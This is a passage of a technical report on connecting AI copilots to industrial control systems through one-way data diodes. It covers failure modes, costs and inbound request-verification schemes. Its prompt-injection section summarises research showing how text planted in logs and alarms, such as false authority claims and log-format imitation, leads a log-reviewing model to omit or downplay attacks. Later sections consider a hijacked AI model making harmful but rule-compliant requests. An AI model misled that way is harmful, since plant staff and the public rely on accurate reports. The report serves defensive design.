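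Comparing the replica with the source is awkward across a diode because nothing outside can query the plant historian. The inside server can instead send an hourly count and average for each tag, digitally signed with a key that stays in the plant. Another machine can check the signature and compare the figures with the replica. This would reveal values that someone later changed or deleted, but not values that were already wrong when the inside server signed them. An operator can also occasionally compare the control room's screen with the replica, which is a good way to find a tag with the wrong units.

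The stuck gauge needs an independent measurement. For a tank of volume *V*, the expected change in level over a time *t*, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta L = \frac{100\,(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,t}{V}$$

At the works, this comes to 11.5 points an hour, while the frozen gauge shows no change. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the combined error is at most 0.8 points an hour. The works could raise an alarm at a difference of three points and restart the calculation every hour. The alarm would normally reveal the stuck gauge within about half an hour, and meter errors would not trigger it. A leak might also trigger the alarm, which would be useful.

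An attacker inside the plant could falsify the flow and level readings so that they agree. One version of Stuxnet replayed recorded normal readings during its attack. A diode would have passed such readings on unchanged, and an AI model would have reported a healthy process. Only a check that the attacker can't alter, such as a person looking at the tank, would reveal the problem.

Missing data can be as misleading as false data. When Taukoor and colleagues ran tests without giving the model the equipment's state, some replies included a note that values were missing but still relied on assumed ones. They recommend that such systems let the model withhold a decision. At the works, the software around the copilot could enforce this by blocking answers about the inlet unless it has a recent level reading with a good quality flag.

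The copilot's information about the plant can also be incomplete. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant built for two gas power plants, where a wrong explanation of a fault could mislead responders. The first prototype used a model to reconstruct the control logic from PDF printouts. The final version loads the authoritative export into a versioned database, searches it with fixed software, and uses the language model mainly to explain the results. This removes a source of error, but someone still has to load a new export whenever the control logic changes.

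### Misleading text in alarms and logs

Alarm descriptions, login records and operators' notes can contain instructions to a language model, while a tank level can't because it is only a number. If someone tries to log in to the plant's remote access portal with an instruction as the user name, the failed attempt may end up in a log. The gateway then carries the log out to the copilot in the permitted direction.

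In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this kind of attack on a model that reviews security logs. Their attacker had no password and no access to the defender's network, and could only send traffic to a public service. In each test, the researchers added misleading text to 120 records of attacks and measured how often the model's answer favoured the attacker.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority did so for 68% of the records when there was no defence, and for 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's formatting spoiled 96% of them without a defence and 27% when a filter removed suspicious words. The spoiled summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so a program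 that searches for a false "harmless" label would miss nearly all of them.

Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and tested only one older model, GPT-4o mini. Current models may resist these attacks better, but a plant should test the model it uses. The tested model couldn't run commands or change anything, so read-only access does not protect a copilot from these attacks. At a plant, a summary that omits a break-in could give the attacker more time in the control network.

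The best defence is to export less free text. The gateway can send each alarm as a number, and the outside server can look up the description in a fixed list the plant wrote. That way, an attacker who renames a device can't change the text the copilot reads. This doesn't work for operators' notes, which have to be free text and often explain why a reading looks odd.

Documents cause the same problem. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines how text planted in industrial documents could make a model falsify or omit information when it writes new documents from old ones. The paper considers this a particular concern because other technical work may depend on the results. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a design for an assistant at the physics laboratory CERN, combines filters with answers that show the passages behind them. An operator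 could then notice that a reassuring answer rests on a strange log entry, but only by reading the passages.

### Stolen data

A diode that protects the plant from outside attackers doesn't keep the exported data secret. Someone who breaks into the replica can copy years of readings, and one of the WF-500 flaws let attackers read files on the gateway's servers without logging in. Malware inside the plant might also use the gateway to send out data not meant for export, although the attacker couldn't send instructions back over the same link.

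An attacker can use the stolen data to prepare a later attack by another route. Chlorine readings are of little help, but the PLC programs that an engineering copilot needs show which registers hold the set-points and what the safety checks are. An attacker could study these programs for months before trying to get a laptop or a USB stick into the plant.

Encryption, accounts with narrow permissions and short storage periods reduce this risk, but they can't recover a copy that someone has already taken. The plant can change a stolen password in minutes, but it can't easily change its pipe layout. It should therefore decide what to export before it installs the gateway, and keep the most sensitive engineering files on a separate server. Some sites also have policies that restrict which data may leave the plant, which is why Fu and Gabriel ran their language model on site.

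### The operator as a route

An operator who trusts the copilot may carry out bad advice, whether it comes from an attacker or a mistake. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that a wrong answer about a machine's sensors could mislead maintenance staff and operators. No device on the network can distinguish a set-point the operator chose from one the copilot suggested.

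The simplest control is a rule that operators check the relevant reading on their own screen before they act. In the tank example, this would catch the error if the gateway had stopped or someone had falsified the replica, because the control room screen would still show 96%. It would not catch a stuck gauge, which would show 50% on both screens.

The equipment can also reject a dangerous command. Taukoor and colleagues wrote a simple program that applied the safety rules directly to the equipment's state, and it classified all 15 pairs correctly, partly because the same rules defined the correct answers. The result is still a good reason to leave the final check to fixed rules in the PLC, which reads the live level, rather than to a language model that reads a copy.

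If the PLC's rule uses the stuck gauge, however, the PLC will let the operator open the inlet at 96%. The works needs a limit that is independent of both the gauge and the PLC, such as a float switch that closes the inlet valves directly when the water reaches 97%. The switch works whether the bad advice came from an attacker, a frozen value or the operator's own mistake. Staff need to test it regularly and remember to reconnect it if they disable it for maintenance.

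Such limits prevent the worst outcomes but permit a lot of bad advice. Suppose the dosing system refuses any chlorine set-point above 2 milligrams per litre. A copilot that recommends 1.6 when 0.8 would do can waste chlorine and spoil the taste of the water without reaching the limit. One that recommends too little may leave the water poorly disinfected, so the system needs a minimum too. Within the permitted range, the works has to rely on its operators' judgement and on laboratory tests that don't depend on the copilot's data.

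### Threats and controls

| Threat | Does the diode stop it? | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Command from the AI system over the historian link | Yes | Correct installation and controlled access to the hardware |
| Attack through remote maintenance | No | Multi-factor login, approval, time limits, and disconnection between sessions |
| Malware on portable media | No | Scanning, file fingerprints, disabled ports |
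| Infected vendor laptop | No | Plant-owned laptops, comparison of PLC programs after visits |
| Wireless link or forgotten cable | No | Inventory, radio survey, cable checks, unplugging test |
| Flaw in the outside server | Stops the attack from crossing the link | Updates, separate management networks |
| Flaw in the inside server | Only for attackers with no other way to reach the server | Updates, separate management networks, restricted access inside the plant |
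| Stale or missing readings | No | Heartbeats, time stamps, quality flags, a copilot that can decline to answer |
| False readings | No | Signed summaries, comparison with independent measurements |
| Misleading text in alarms, logs or documents | No | Alarm codes instead of free text, filters, visible sources |
| Theft of exported data | No | Fewer exported tags and files, encryption, narrow accounts |
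| Bad advice that an operator carries out | No | Checks on the operator's own screen, PLC rules, independent process limits |

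## What one-way designs cost in integration and operation

A diode blocks a technician's support session as well as an attacker's command, and much of the cost of a one-way design comes from replacing functions that the plant used to get over a two-way link. The course notes *Data Diodes* (OT Security Notes, 2026) advise against diodes where equipment needs two-way communication or remote engineering access, where the product doesn't support the plant's protocols, or where the price is too high for the risk.

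### What stops working

| Function | Usual substitute | What the plant still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to live devices | The inside server polls on a fixed schedule | Values that nobody chose to export |
| Acknowledgements | Serial numbers and error correction | The sender's knowledge of what arrived |
| Requests for missing history | Scheduled resends | Time, while the gap stays open |
| Remote support | A copy of the operator's screen, and a phone call | The technician's ability to make the repair |
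| Central login | A user directory inside the plant | A single place to delete an account |
| Time synchronization | A clock inside the plant | Staff time to maintain it |
| Patching | A separate way to bring updates in | Speed |
| Tools that expect a two-way session | Imitation servers and relay programs | Features that the substitute lacks |

*Data Diodes*, by Jensen, Coleman and Romansky, includes operator screens among the things a diode can send out. For remote support, a pump maker's technician can watch the screen from another city and tell the operator what to change. This has the advantage that the operator sees every change before it happens. But if a fault appears when nobody on site can follow the instructions, the plant has to wait for a visit.

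Lists exported from the plant can help with managing logins and patching. With a daily list of active accounts, the personnel department can spot one that still belongs to an engineer who left last month. A list of installed software versions lets staff outside the plant prepare the right updates, though someone still has to bring them in.

Clocks on the two sides of the diode can drift apart. An ordinary computer clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million drifts 1.7 seconds a day, or 30 seconds in about 17 days. If the outside server treats readings more than 30 seconds old as stale, every new reading will look stale once the plant's clock is 30 seconds behind the server's, and old readings will look fresh for too long if the plant's clock is ahead. The plant can avoid this by sending its time out over the diode to set the outside server's clock.

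Some two-way tools are easy to adapt to a one-way link. Story and den Besten wrote an MQTT relay in about 40 lines of Python. It subscribes to messages inside the plant and republishes them outside. The relay forwards only each message's topic and content, so a tool that relies on other MQTT features may need more work.

Vendors may charge extra for the protocols a plant needs most. In Owl Cyber Defense's *Diodes Guide Data Diode Solutions Suite* (2024), the lowest software tier supports neither OPC UA nor the company's transfer service for PI historians. The middle tier supports both for an additional charge. According to Story and den Besten, commercial diodes from different vendors don't work together, so a plant that changes vendor has to replace both ends.

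OPSWAT sells a gateway that avoids much of this work by letting replies back in. The OPC Foundation's *MetaDefender Bilateral Security Gateway* (2026) describes a "bilateral mechanism" that handles the replies plant historians and databases need, without changes to the applications. But a plant that wants hard enforcement should ask what those replies contain and whether anything outside the plant can influence them.

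Diodes should save some maintenance. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) contrasts firewalls, which need regular firmware upgrades, with diodes, which seldom need patches. That is true of the optical hardware but not of a whole gateway, as the 17 flaws in Waterfall's server software show.

### One hour offline

Suppose the gateway's outside server fails at 14:00 and comes back at 15:00. The works has 20,000 tags and takes one 40-byte sample of each per second, so the replica is missing 72 million samples, or 2.88 gigabytes. A 100 Mbit/s link that also carries 6.4 Mbit/s of live data can resend them in

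$$\frac{2.88 \times 8{,}000\ \text{Mbit}}{100 - 6.4\ \text{Mbit/s}} \approx 246\ \text{seconds}$$

or about four minutes.

The inside server has the data but may not detect the gap. The splitter in Story and den Besten's diode makes the sender detect a working link even if the fibre to the receiver breaks. The inside server would therefore send readings for the whole hour to a machine that is down, without recording an error.

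Software inside the plant can find the gap in its own records when it restarts after a crash and resend the missing data immediately, but after a failure outside, someone has to notice the gap and phone the plant.

Resending on a schedule is more dependable. The inside server could send every sample immediately, again an hour later and again a day later. This would triple the traffic to 19.2 Mbit/s, less than a fifth of the link's capacity. By 16:00 the replica has the missing hour, and even after an outage of almost a day, it's complete within another day. The receiving software has to recognize duplicates and accept old samples that arrive after newer ones. Any AI model that has already calculated an average for the missing hour has to recalculate it.

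This requires spare capacity. On a 10 Mbit/s link, three copies don't fit, and resending the missing hour of data once takes an hour and 47 minutes. A plant that sizes its link only for live data may save a little on hardware but have gaps in its data for much longer.

Vendors offer automatic recovery too. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Bridging the IT/OT Gap Securely*, its diode and the VTScada control software together provide "automated bulk synchronization" to cover interruptions. A buyer should ask what triggers it, and test it by switching off the outside server.

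The receiving program may also need restarting after a failure. In Story and den Besten's tests, the receiver of one program, lidi, never exited after a failed transfer, so they stopped it after 60 seconds. The receiver of another, UDPcast, once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening message. An unattended gateway therefore needs a second program that detects when the receiver has stalled and restarts it.

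### What plants pay

Public prices range from about $70 for Story and den Besten's parts to more than $100,000. ESTCP (2021), a US Defense Department programme that tests energy and environmental technology, says diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection. The Department of Energy's *PROJECT PROFILE* gives a similar figure per diode. Both describe projects to develop a cheaper diode made by Fend, and one of the three sources Story and den Besten cite for such prices is a Fend web page. The $100,000 figure may be right for large installations, but these sources are less independent than they look.

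Some government contracts are much smaller. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and hydroelectric plants, bought an unspecified number of diodes from Owl for $25,625, according to the bureau's notice *Data Diodes* (2016). The bureau's *WATERFALL DATA DIODE SOFTWARE SUPPORT* (2018) lists $8,725.47 for support of another vendor's diode software. In Britain, the Crown Commercial Service's *CCIS16A35 Provision of Data Diode Support* shows £9,844 for 16 months of support, or about £7,400 a year.

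Support is a recurring cost for as long as the plant uses the product. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Award for OWL Cyber Defense Data Diode Software Support Renewal* (2026) describes an annual renewal but gives no price. The Army Contracting Command's *Notice of Intent to Award Sole Source for BAE SYSTEMS* lists two diodes and, on separate lines, six units of software maintenance and support.

The works could use these prices to estimate the cost of a gateway over five years. The estimate assumes that the 2018 support price covers one year and that staff time costs $72 an hour, the rate in a vendor's comparison. The numbers of staff hours and visits are invented.

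| Item | Basis | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Bureau of Reclamation award, 2016 | $25,600 |
| Software support | Bureau of Reclamation award, 2018, paid every year | $43,600 |
| Installation | 80 hours | $5,800 |
| Upkeep | 4 hours a month | $17,300 |
| Extra vendor visits | Two a year at $1,500 each | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | **$107,300** |

The total comes to roughly $21,500 a year, of which hardware is only about a quarter. The prices are old and come from different products, so a current quote could be much higher or lower.

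The estimate leaves out a second historian licence, which none of these contracts includes. The licence could be one of the larger costs, but a replica behind firewalls needs it too.

Firewalls can be expensive too. The City of Fresno's *Approve the purchase of Cisco Secure Firewalls* recommends spending up to $336,087 on firewalls, materials and installation to separate the city's SCADA network. That figure covers a whole network project, so it isn't a fair comparison with a single link, but it shows why a plant should compare complete quotes, including labour, rather than hardware prices alone.

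### The case for a $5,000 diode

ESTCP put Fend's diode at a twentieth of the usual price, which would be about $5,000. Army and Navy teams tried and failed to send data backwards through it or disable it. In the functional tests, it carried files and live data in several common protocols.

OPSWAT's *Data Diodes* compares this product with other ways of collecting data from a building or plant. The figures come from a vendor, since OPSWAT now sells Fend's diodes, though OPSWAT attributes the analysis to ESTCP.

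| Alternative | Cost of the alternative | Time for the diode to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying disks or drives | $2,100–$10,000 a year | 0.5–2.4 years |
| New industrial firewall | $3,000, then $600–$2,000 a year | 1–4 years |
| Firewall already in place | $600–$2,000 a year | 2.5–8.3 years |
| Separate equipment network | $5,000–$12,500 per site, plus any fibre between sites | Immediate |
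| Hard-wired connections | $30,000–$50,000 | Immediate |

The payback periods are consistent with a diode that costs $5,000 to buy and nothing to run. For a firewall already in place, dividing $5,000 by annual running costs of $2,000 and $600 gives the 2.5 and 8.3 years. If the diode needed even $600 a year in support or staff time, it would never pay for itself against the firewall with the lowest running costs. With a support contract like the Bureau of Reclamation's, it would cost more than every firewall in the table.

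A small diode may not need such a contract, but it may not suit the plant's main historian link. ESTCP warns that some projects could exceed the bandwidth of these diodes and that others would need extra equipment to convert their data. A small diode is better suited to a remote pumping station with a few dozen measurements.

The savings are most convincing at sites with no data connection. ESTCP describes energy contracts in which someone physically collects hard drives, at a cost of thousands of dollars, and the data can be six months old. OPSWAT's figure for a site that burns a DVD every day is more modest, at $2,190 a year for five minutes of work a day. A warning about a failing pump is useless six months late, so for an AI model meant to detect such failures, the age of the data matters more than the labour.

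### What the AI system loses

An AI team often learns which measurements matter by trying them, but behind a diode, each new tag requires a change on the inside server. If approving that change takes six weeks and the export includes only data from then on, the team must wait months more for enough training data. The inside server should therefore send the tag's history too. A year of one tag at 40 bytes a second is 1.26 gigabytes, which takes less than two minutes to send on the spare capacity of the 100 Mbit/s link.

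The AI also can't run experiments on the process, and old records are a poor substitute when a PLC has kept the result steady. Suppose the chlorine left in the water equals the dose minus what the dirt in the river water uses up. On a clear day the dirt uses 0.5 milligrams per litre, the PLC doses 1.3, and 0.8 remains. After rain the dirt uses 0.9, the PLC doses 1.7, and 0.8 still remains. In the records, the dose rises by about 30% and the remaining chlorine doesn't change. A model trained only on those two columns could wrongly estimate that the dose has no effect.

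Measuring the river water's chlorine demand would help, as would a planned test in which an operator raises the dose slightly for an hour while the river is steady and the diode carries the results out. With write access, the AI could run many such tests itself, but few water companies would want it to. Being unable to run them may be a smaller loss than it sounds, even for cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an AI controller for commercial buildings whose developers trained it on existing data because exploring on a live building is expensive and unsafe.

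Feedback is also slower. If the copilot recommends a lower dose at 10:00, the operator may follow the advice at 11:00, follow half of it or ignore it. Unless the plant exports its set-points and the operator's log, the copilot can't distinguish bad advice from advice the operator didn't follow.

The largest loss is closed-loop control, in which the AI measures the result of each action and immediately chooses the next one. Every five minutes, the building controller in the survey could choose twelve set-points and switch equipment on or off. That is up to 3,456 set-point values a day, more than an operator can enter by hand, so an AI that can only advise has to recommend simpler and less frequent changes.

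### Savings from controlling cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google system that began in 2016 by recommending cooling changes and later made them itself. The data centre operators had asked for this. In a statement quoted by ITOps Times, Google said the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision".

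The operators had also learned from the AI's advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. Operators can keep using such lessons without a connection to the AI, so a one-way design keeps some of the benefit.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that, according to Google, direct control improved energy use by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. It also gives Google's figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy for the company's earlier machine-learning work. These figures don't show whether advice worked better than direct control, because they come from different periods and may have different baselines.

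The two commercial buildings provide cleaner evidence. Google and DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, to compare AI control with the existing control on the live cooling systems. AI control cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Both experiments were short, and neither included operators who followed the AI's advice by hand, so they don't show whether AI control saves more energy than advice would.

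Newer research hasn't filled this gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned control cuts cooling costs by a low double-digit percentage, but finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind algorithm development. It also notes that researchers who build good forecasting models rarely measure how much energy the forecasts save.

A site can still estimate the savings it would give up with a one-way design. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on electricity for cooling, AI control would save 12%, and operators following the AI's advice would achieve half of that saving. The one-way design then forgoes $60,000 a year, nearly three times the annual cost of the gateway. Under the same assumptions, a building that spends $50,000 a year on cooling would forgo $3,000 a year. The estimate depends heavily on the one-half figure, which is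 a guess.

The owner of the larger site has a strong reason to want a return path, or to run the controller inside the plant. Before deciding, the owner can run the AI outside the plant and log what it would have done, which needs no inward link. But because nobody took those actions, any estimate of their effects is only as good as the model's predictions.

The cooling results are a poor reason to give an AI control of the chlorine dose. Cooling suits AI control unusually well because the goal is clear and energy use is easy to measure. The works' PLC already keeps the chlorine close to its set-point, so the AI could improve only the choice of set-point. That might save a little chlorine, but a mistake could harm the whole town.

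### Avoided incidents and compliance work

The gateway pays for itself through avoided incidents if the average incident costs more than

$$L = \frac{C}{\Delta p}$$

where *C* is its annual cost and Δ*p* is how much it lowers the yearly chance of an incident. In the earlier invented example, a diode lowered the chance of a break-in from 4.9% to 3.0%. With an annual cost of $21,500, the average incident would have to cost at least $1.1 million. If the site also forgoes $60,000 a year in energy savings, the threshold is $4.3 million. This somewhat overstates the case against the diode, because the alternative is a firewall that also costs money.

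Some incidents are expensive enough to justify a one-way link. The Hatch shutdown, which such a link would have prevented, took a reactor of roughly 900 megawatts offline for 48 hours. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the lost electricity was worth about $2.2 million. Fend claims on a sales slide that downtime from an attack can cost $1 million an hour, which may be true of some factories. But customers of the smaller Polish heating plant never lost heat, so the cost there may have been far lower.

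The probability is even harder to estimate than the cost. If the diode lowers the yearly chance of an incident by only 0.2 percentage points, the threshold rises to about $10.7 million. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate for a particular plant, and a vendor or finance department can easily pick the one that suits its case.

Compliance savings are easier to estimate because a utility can count the hours. For a substation that would otherwise take on the 37 extra CIP requirements Jensen described, a $21,500 gateway breaks even in a year if each requirement takes about eight hours at $72 an hour. Many probably take longer, though some of that work would also have improved security. Jensen, Coleman and Romansky count more than 100 Owl installations in the high-voltage grid. That count, which comes partly from a vendor, shows that utilities find diodes worth buying, but not how much they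 save.

Story and den Besten cite a 2024 industry survey that found lower adoption of diodes than of other security technologies and suggested that a "reputation for complexity and cost" might be the reason. The contract notices, vendor tables and cooling experiments don't show whether that reputation is fair. That would take a comparison of incidents, staff hours and lost production over several years at similar plants with and without diodes. Until someone does that study, a plant can learn most from its own first year by recording every hour spent on the gateway, gap in the replica and repair that had to wait for a visit.

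## Sending updates and requests back into the plant

Almost every plant behind a one-way link still has to bring some data in. Its computers need security patches and antivirus updates, and a factory that makes products in batches needs new recipes and production orders. CISA warns that AI models of an industrial process can drift over time, so a model running inside the plant eventually needs a retrained replacement. The owner may also want the plant to act on an outside model's suggestions without an operator typing in each one.

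The water treatment works could use any of five methods for this, or different ones for different jobs:

| Method | Who can start a transfer | What the plant can check | What an AI system outside could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable media | An employee who carries them in | The files | The contents of files it helped to write |
| Switched gateway | Someone at the device, or a schedule set there | The files | The same |
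| Inward diode with a filter | A sender outside | Each message, against a fixed format | Anything the format can express |
| Timed remote access | Someone on site, a timer or a signal from inside | The user's login and actions | Anything the user can do, if it controls the user's computer |
| NAMUR's verification of requests | An approved application outside | The sender, the request and the state of the plant | Which permitted changes happen, and when |

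### Portable media and switched gateways

An employee can carry a patch in on a USB stick after the scan and fingerprint check described earlier. No AI system outside the plant can start this transfer, but its work can still get past the diode this way, for example when an engineer carries in a change to the dosing program that the copilot drafted. A virus scanner won't detect a wrong chlorine limit in the new program, so an engineer has to compare it with the old one line by line.

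A SecurityWeek article cites portable media as an argument against diodes. It reports that diode makers suggested carrying files in by hand or using a dial-up line, and objects that removable media infect machines at least as effectively as a network does. The article prefers a well-managed firewall, though it concedes that users can't misconfigure a diode. It gives that advantage too little weight, because misconfigured firewalls often let attackers in. But a plant that installs a diode and then accepts any USB stick loses much of the diode's protection.

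A switched gateway replaces the stick with a link whose direction staff can reverse. Waterfall Security's *Unidirectional Gateway* page describes one called the FLIP, which normally sends plant data out. When someone presses a button on the device, or at a time scheduled through its management port, the hardware reverses direction and the software sends updates in. It never sends both ways at once. Scheduling requires a physical connection to the port, so staff would have to make sure that the port isn't left plugged into the business network.

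Digital Bond Labs, a security testing company, examined the FLIP in 2015. According to the vendor's summary, Waterfall Security's *Digital Bond Labs assess FLIP technology’s unidirectional security* (2015), the testers found no way to turn it into an interactive two-way channel or to reverse it remotely from either network. They also preferred it to USB sticks, with the sound reasoning that it gives the plant one entry point to harden and monitor, while a stick can infect every machine it is plugged into.

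The FLIP is still a two-way link over the course of a day. Some plants reverse theirs several times daily to fetch updates. Malware that arrives in the morning can send out its findings that afternoon and receive new instructions at the next reversal. With three reversals a day, an attacker gets about a thousand exchanges a year. That is far too slow for someone exploring a network by hand, but the intruder at the large Polish heat and power company had months to work.

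Each reversal also interrupts the data going out. If the works reverses its gateway for ten minutes, the inside server has to store 480 megabytes of readings, which then take about 41 seconds to send over a 100 Mbit/s link. The server should store security events too, because losing them is especially risky while files are entering the plant.

### Timed remote access

Some repairs need a technician who can see a screen and try different fixes. Waterfall Security's *Secure Bypass* (2023) describes a module that sits beside a one-way gateway and temporarily connects ordinary remote access equipment to the outside network. A button, a key, a timer or a signal from the protected network can activate the module. A built-in timer ends the connection, typically after 30 to 90 minutes according to Waterfall Security's *Access my OT networks, safely*.

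While the module is on, the plant has an ordinary two-way connection, protected only by the checks in the remote access software and the judgement of whoever is watching. Short sessions limit the exposure, but a program that an attacker installs during one keeps running after the connection is cut. If possible, the plant should also have the shift supervisor turn the module on with a physical key rather than rely on a signal from inside the control network, because malware there might be able to send that signal.

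### Two diodes in opposite directions

A plant that needs to receive messages all day could install a second diode pointing inward. Vendors disagree about how this affects the protection the first diode provides.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diodes and “Unidirectional Gateways”* (2020) claims that a pair of diodes, with unalterable controls on the types of data that may pass each way, is as secure as any design based on unidirectional gateways. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) calls every incoming information flow a potential attack vector. Each company is describing a competitor's product, and their own products differ less than their arguments suggest. Owl accepts that some uses, such as sending data out of a nuclear facility, call for strictly one-way flow, and Waterfall Security's *Remote Access* page advertises separate inbound and outbound gateways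 for controlling remote sites.

The non-interference test from the start of this report settles part of the dispute. With a single outward diode, nothing the AI system does changes what the control network receives over the link. Adding an inward diode lets messages into the control network, and the pair fails the test if even one of them comes from the AI system.

The pair can still pass a weaker test. Take the full list of actions *w* and cross out everything the AI system did except the messages that the inward filter accepted. If *q*(*w*) is the list that remains, the control network should see no difference:

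$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(q(w))$$

The AI system can influence the plant only through accepted messages. How much this limits its influence depends on how many different messages can be accepted.

Suppose an AI model outside the plant picks one of 16 pumping schedules each day, and the filter accepts only a number from 1 to 16, once a day. Staff can test all 16 schedules, and all 256 possible transitions from one day's schedule to the next, before they turn the link on. An attacker who takes over the model can choose the most wasteful schedule but can't create a new one. If the filter instead accepts any file up to 20 megabytes, staff can test only a tiny fraction of the possible files.

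Owl Cyber Defense's leaflet quotes an unnamed rival's related objection that most attacks are in the content of network packets, so forwarding the content gives no protection. Owl replies that its products don't forward TCP packets and that they break the protocol at the diode. Owl also says its filtering diode strips off all the packet headers and lets only the content across. This stops attacks on the software that handles network connections, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a dangerous set-point or an infected file is part of the content and would still cross.

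A filter has to interpret a message's content to stop those. Dahlstrom and Taylor's *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes* examines devices that check both format and content inside a single field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one job. Such a chip could check that a message is a number from 1 to 16. The filter would also have no ordinary operating system for an attacker to exploit after taking over the outside server. The plant must still make sure that nobody can reconfigure the chip over the network.

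A pair of diodes can still carry an interactive session, although vendors often present the lack of one as an advantage of one-way hardware. Waterfall's HERA product uses two opposed gateways to provide such a session. Ginter explains how it works in *Hardware-Enforced Remote Access (HERA)*. A remote user's laptop encrypts each keystroke and mouse movement with a key stored in its security chip. The inward gateway's gate array passes only these messages. A computer inside decrypts them and applies them to a temporary virtual machine, and the outward gateway sends back images of its screen.

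Ginter, who works for Waterfall, argues that an attacker who hijacks both internet-facing computers in the device still can't forge a keystroke, because those computers don't hold the cryptographic keys. That is an improvement on a remote access server behind a firewall, but an attacker who controls the authorized laptop doesn't need to forge anything. HERA carries screen images, keystrokes and mouse movements, which are also what an AI agent uses to operate a computer. If a pump technician lets such an agent run the laptop during a session, the agent can do whatever the technician could.

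Dale Peterson's *How Would You Like Your OT Remote Access* (2024) gives a useful outside view of the same product. Peterson, a commentator on industrial security, likes that an attacker can't upload tools, though a short script might still get in one keystroke at a time. Peterson also likes that HERA deletes the virtual machine after each session, although a clever attacker would move to another computer in the plant first. Peterson's main reservation is that HERA can't restrict what a user does. Some software products can limit a boiler company to the boiler, or even to certain tags and a range of values. Waterfall would say that such limits are only software and have flaws. Peterson doesn't accept that the flaws make the limits worthless, which seems right for a plant with many outside vendors.

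Government bodies are more cautious than Owl about pairs of diodes, but they don't reject them. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder to attack and extract information by the same path. This separation helps less if both paths end on the same outside network, because an attacker there can send a message in through one diode and watch its effect in the replica a few seconds later.

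The NCSC objects to pairs in which only software checks what comes in. According to Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, the same principles recommend abstracting the instructions a plant receives, if possible. Sending "schedule 7" instead of a list of register values would be one way to do that. Separate NCSC guidance, for organizations that expect a targeted attack, covers systems that move data between networks with different levels of trust. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes that guidance's approach as a pipeline of functions that together build confidence in the data as it crosses.

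So Owl's claim is true only for very narrow messages, and even then the plant relies on the filter working correctly as well as on the missing light source. A second diode adds risk without any benefit if the AI system only needs to read.

### Requests that the plant can refuse

Under NAMUR's recommendation NE 178, an outside application requests a change instead of sending a command, and software on the plant's side decides whether to make it. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* page dates the recommendation to 10 March 2025. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) describe a version they built that runs on one industrial PC. They say industry has not yet fully put the method into practice.

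The frozen tank level from earlier is a good test. The replica shows 50%, the tank is really 96% full, and an AI model outside asks the works to open the second inlet. The request goes through six steps:

1. **Authentication and authorization.** The PC checks the model's certificate and password, and whether its role allows it to change this equipment.
2. **Request verification.** It checks the request against true-or-false rules, for example that no field is missing.
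3. **Mapping.** It looks up "open second inlet" in a list and finds the valve's actual address, which the model never needs to know. A request that isn't on the list fails.
4. **Propagation.** It stores the request in a queue, ordered by priority, that survives a power cut.
5. **Acceptance.** It reads the live state of the plant and checks that the equipment is ready and any required staff are present.
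6. **Mapping verification.** It works out the new values and checks them against the plant's limits. The works has a rule that the second inlet may open only when the tank is below 80%. The live level is 96%, so the PC rejects the request.

An operator who trusted the copilot might have opened the inlet. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) uses a similar rule in a model of a water tank, where the system may close the inlet valve only if the level is above the midpoint of its limits. The plant owner writes such rules, and a stuck gauge can make them fail, just as it can the PLC's own rules.

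Zhao and colleagues tested eight cases in a laboratory. The system accepted a valid request to set a stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute and correctly handled the other seven, which were faulty in ways such as an unknown user, a missing description or a value out of range. Plant operators submitted the requests by hand because the connection to the cloud wasn't finished.

None of the eight cases involved an approved sender that makes harmful requests within the rules, as a hijacked AI model would. The system accepts relative changes, such as an increase of 30%. Suppose a motor is running at 700 revolutions per minute, its limit is 1,400, and the model sends a request for a 10% increase every few minutes. Each request is valid, and after seven of them the motor is running at 1,364. A limit on the total change per day would catch this.

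Valve World Expo's abstract of NE 178 says that feedback to the sender should report a request's status without revealing internal information. In one of the laboratory tests, the feedback stated that the request had failed because key personnel were not present, which would be useful information for an attacker. The plant could return only "rejected" and keep the reason in its own log.

According to Pakala and Diedrich, who relied on a published article about a draft of NE 178, the recommendation is for plants to accept requests automatically, without human involvement. This makes sense for small, frequent adjustments to a pump, but it fits poorly with CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop when AI controls equipment. The works can follow both if it makes an operator's confirmation one of the conditions in step 5 for any change that matters. For the chlorine dose, it could follow the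 French agency ANSSI, which rules out any flow from the business network to a system that dangerous.

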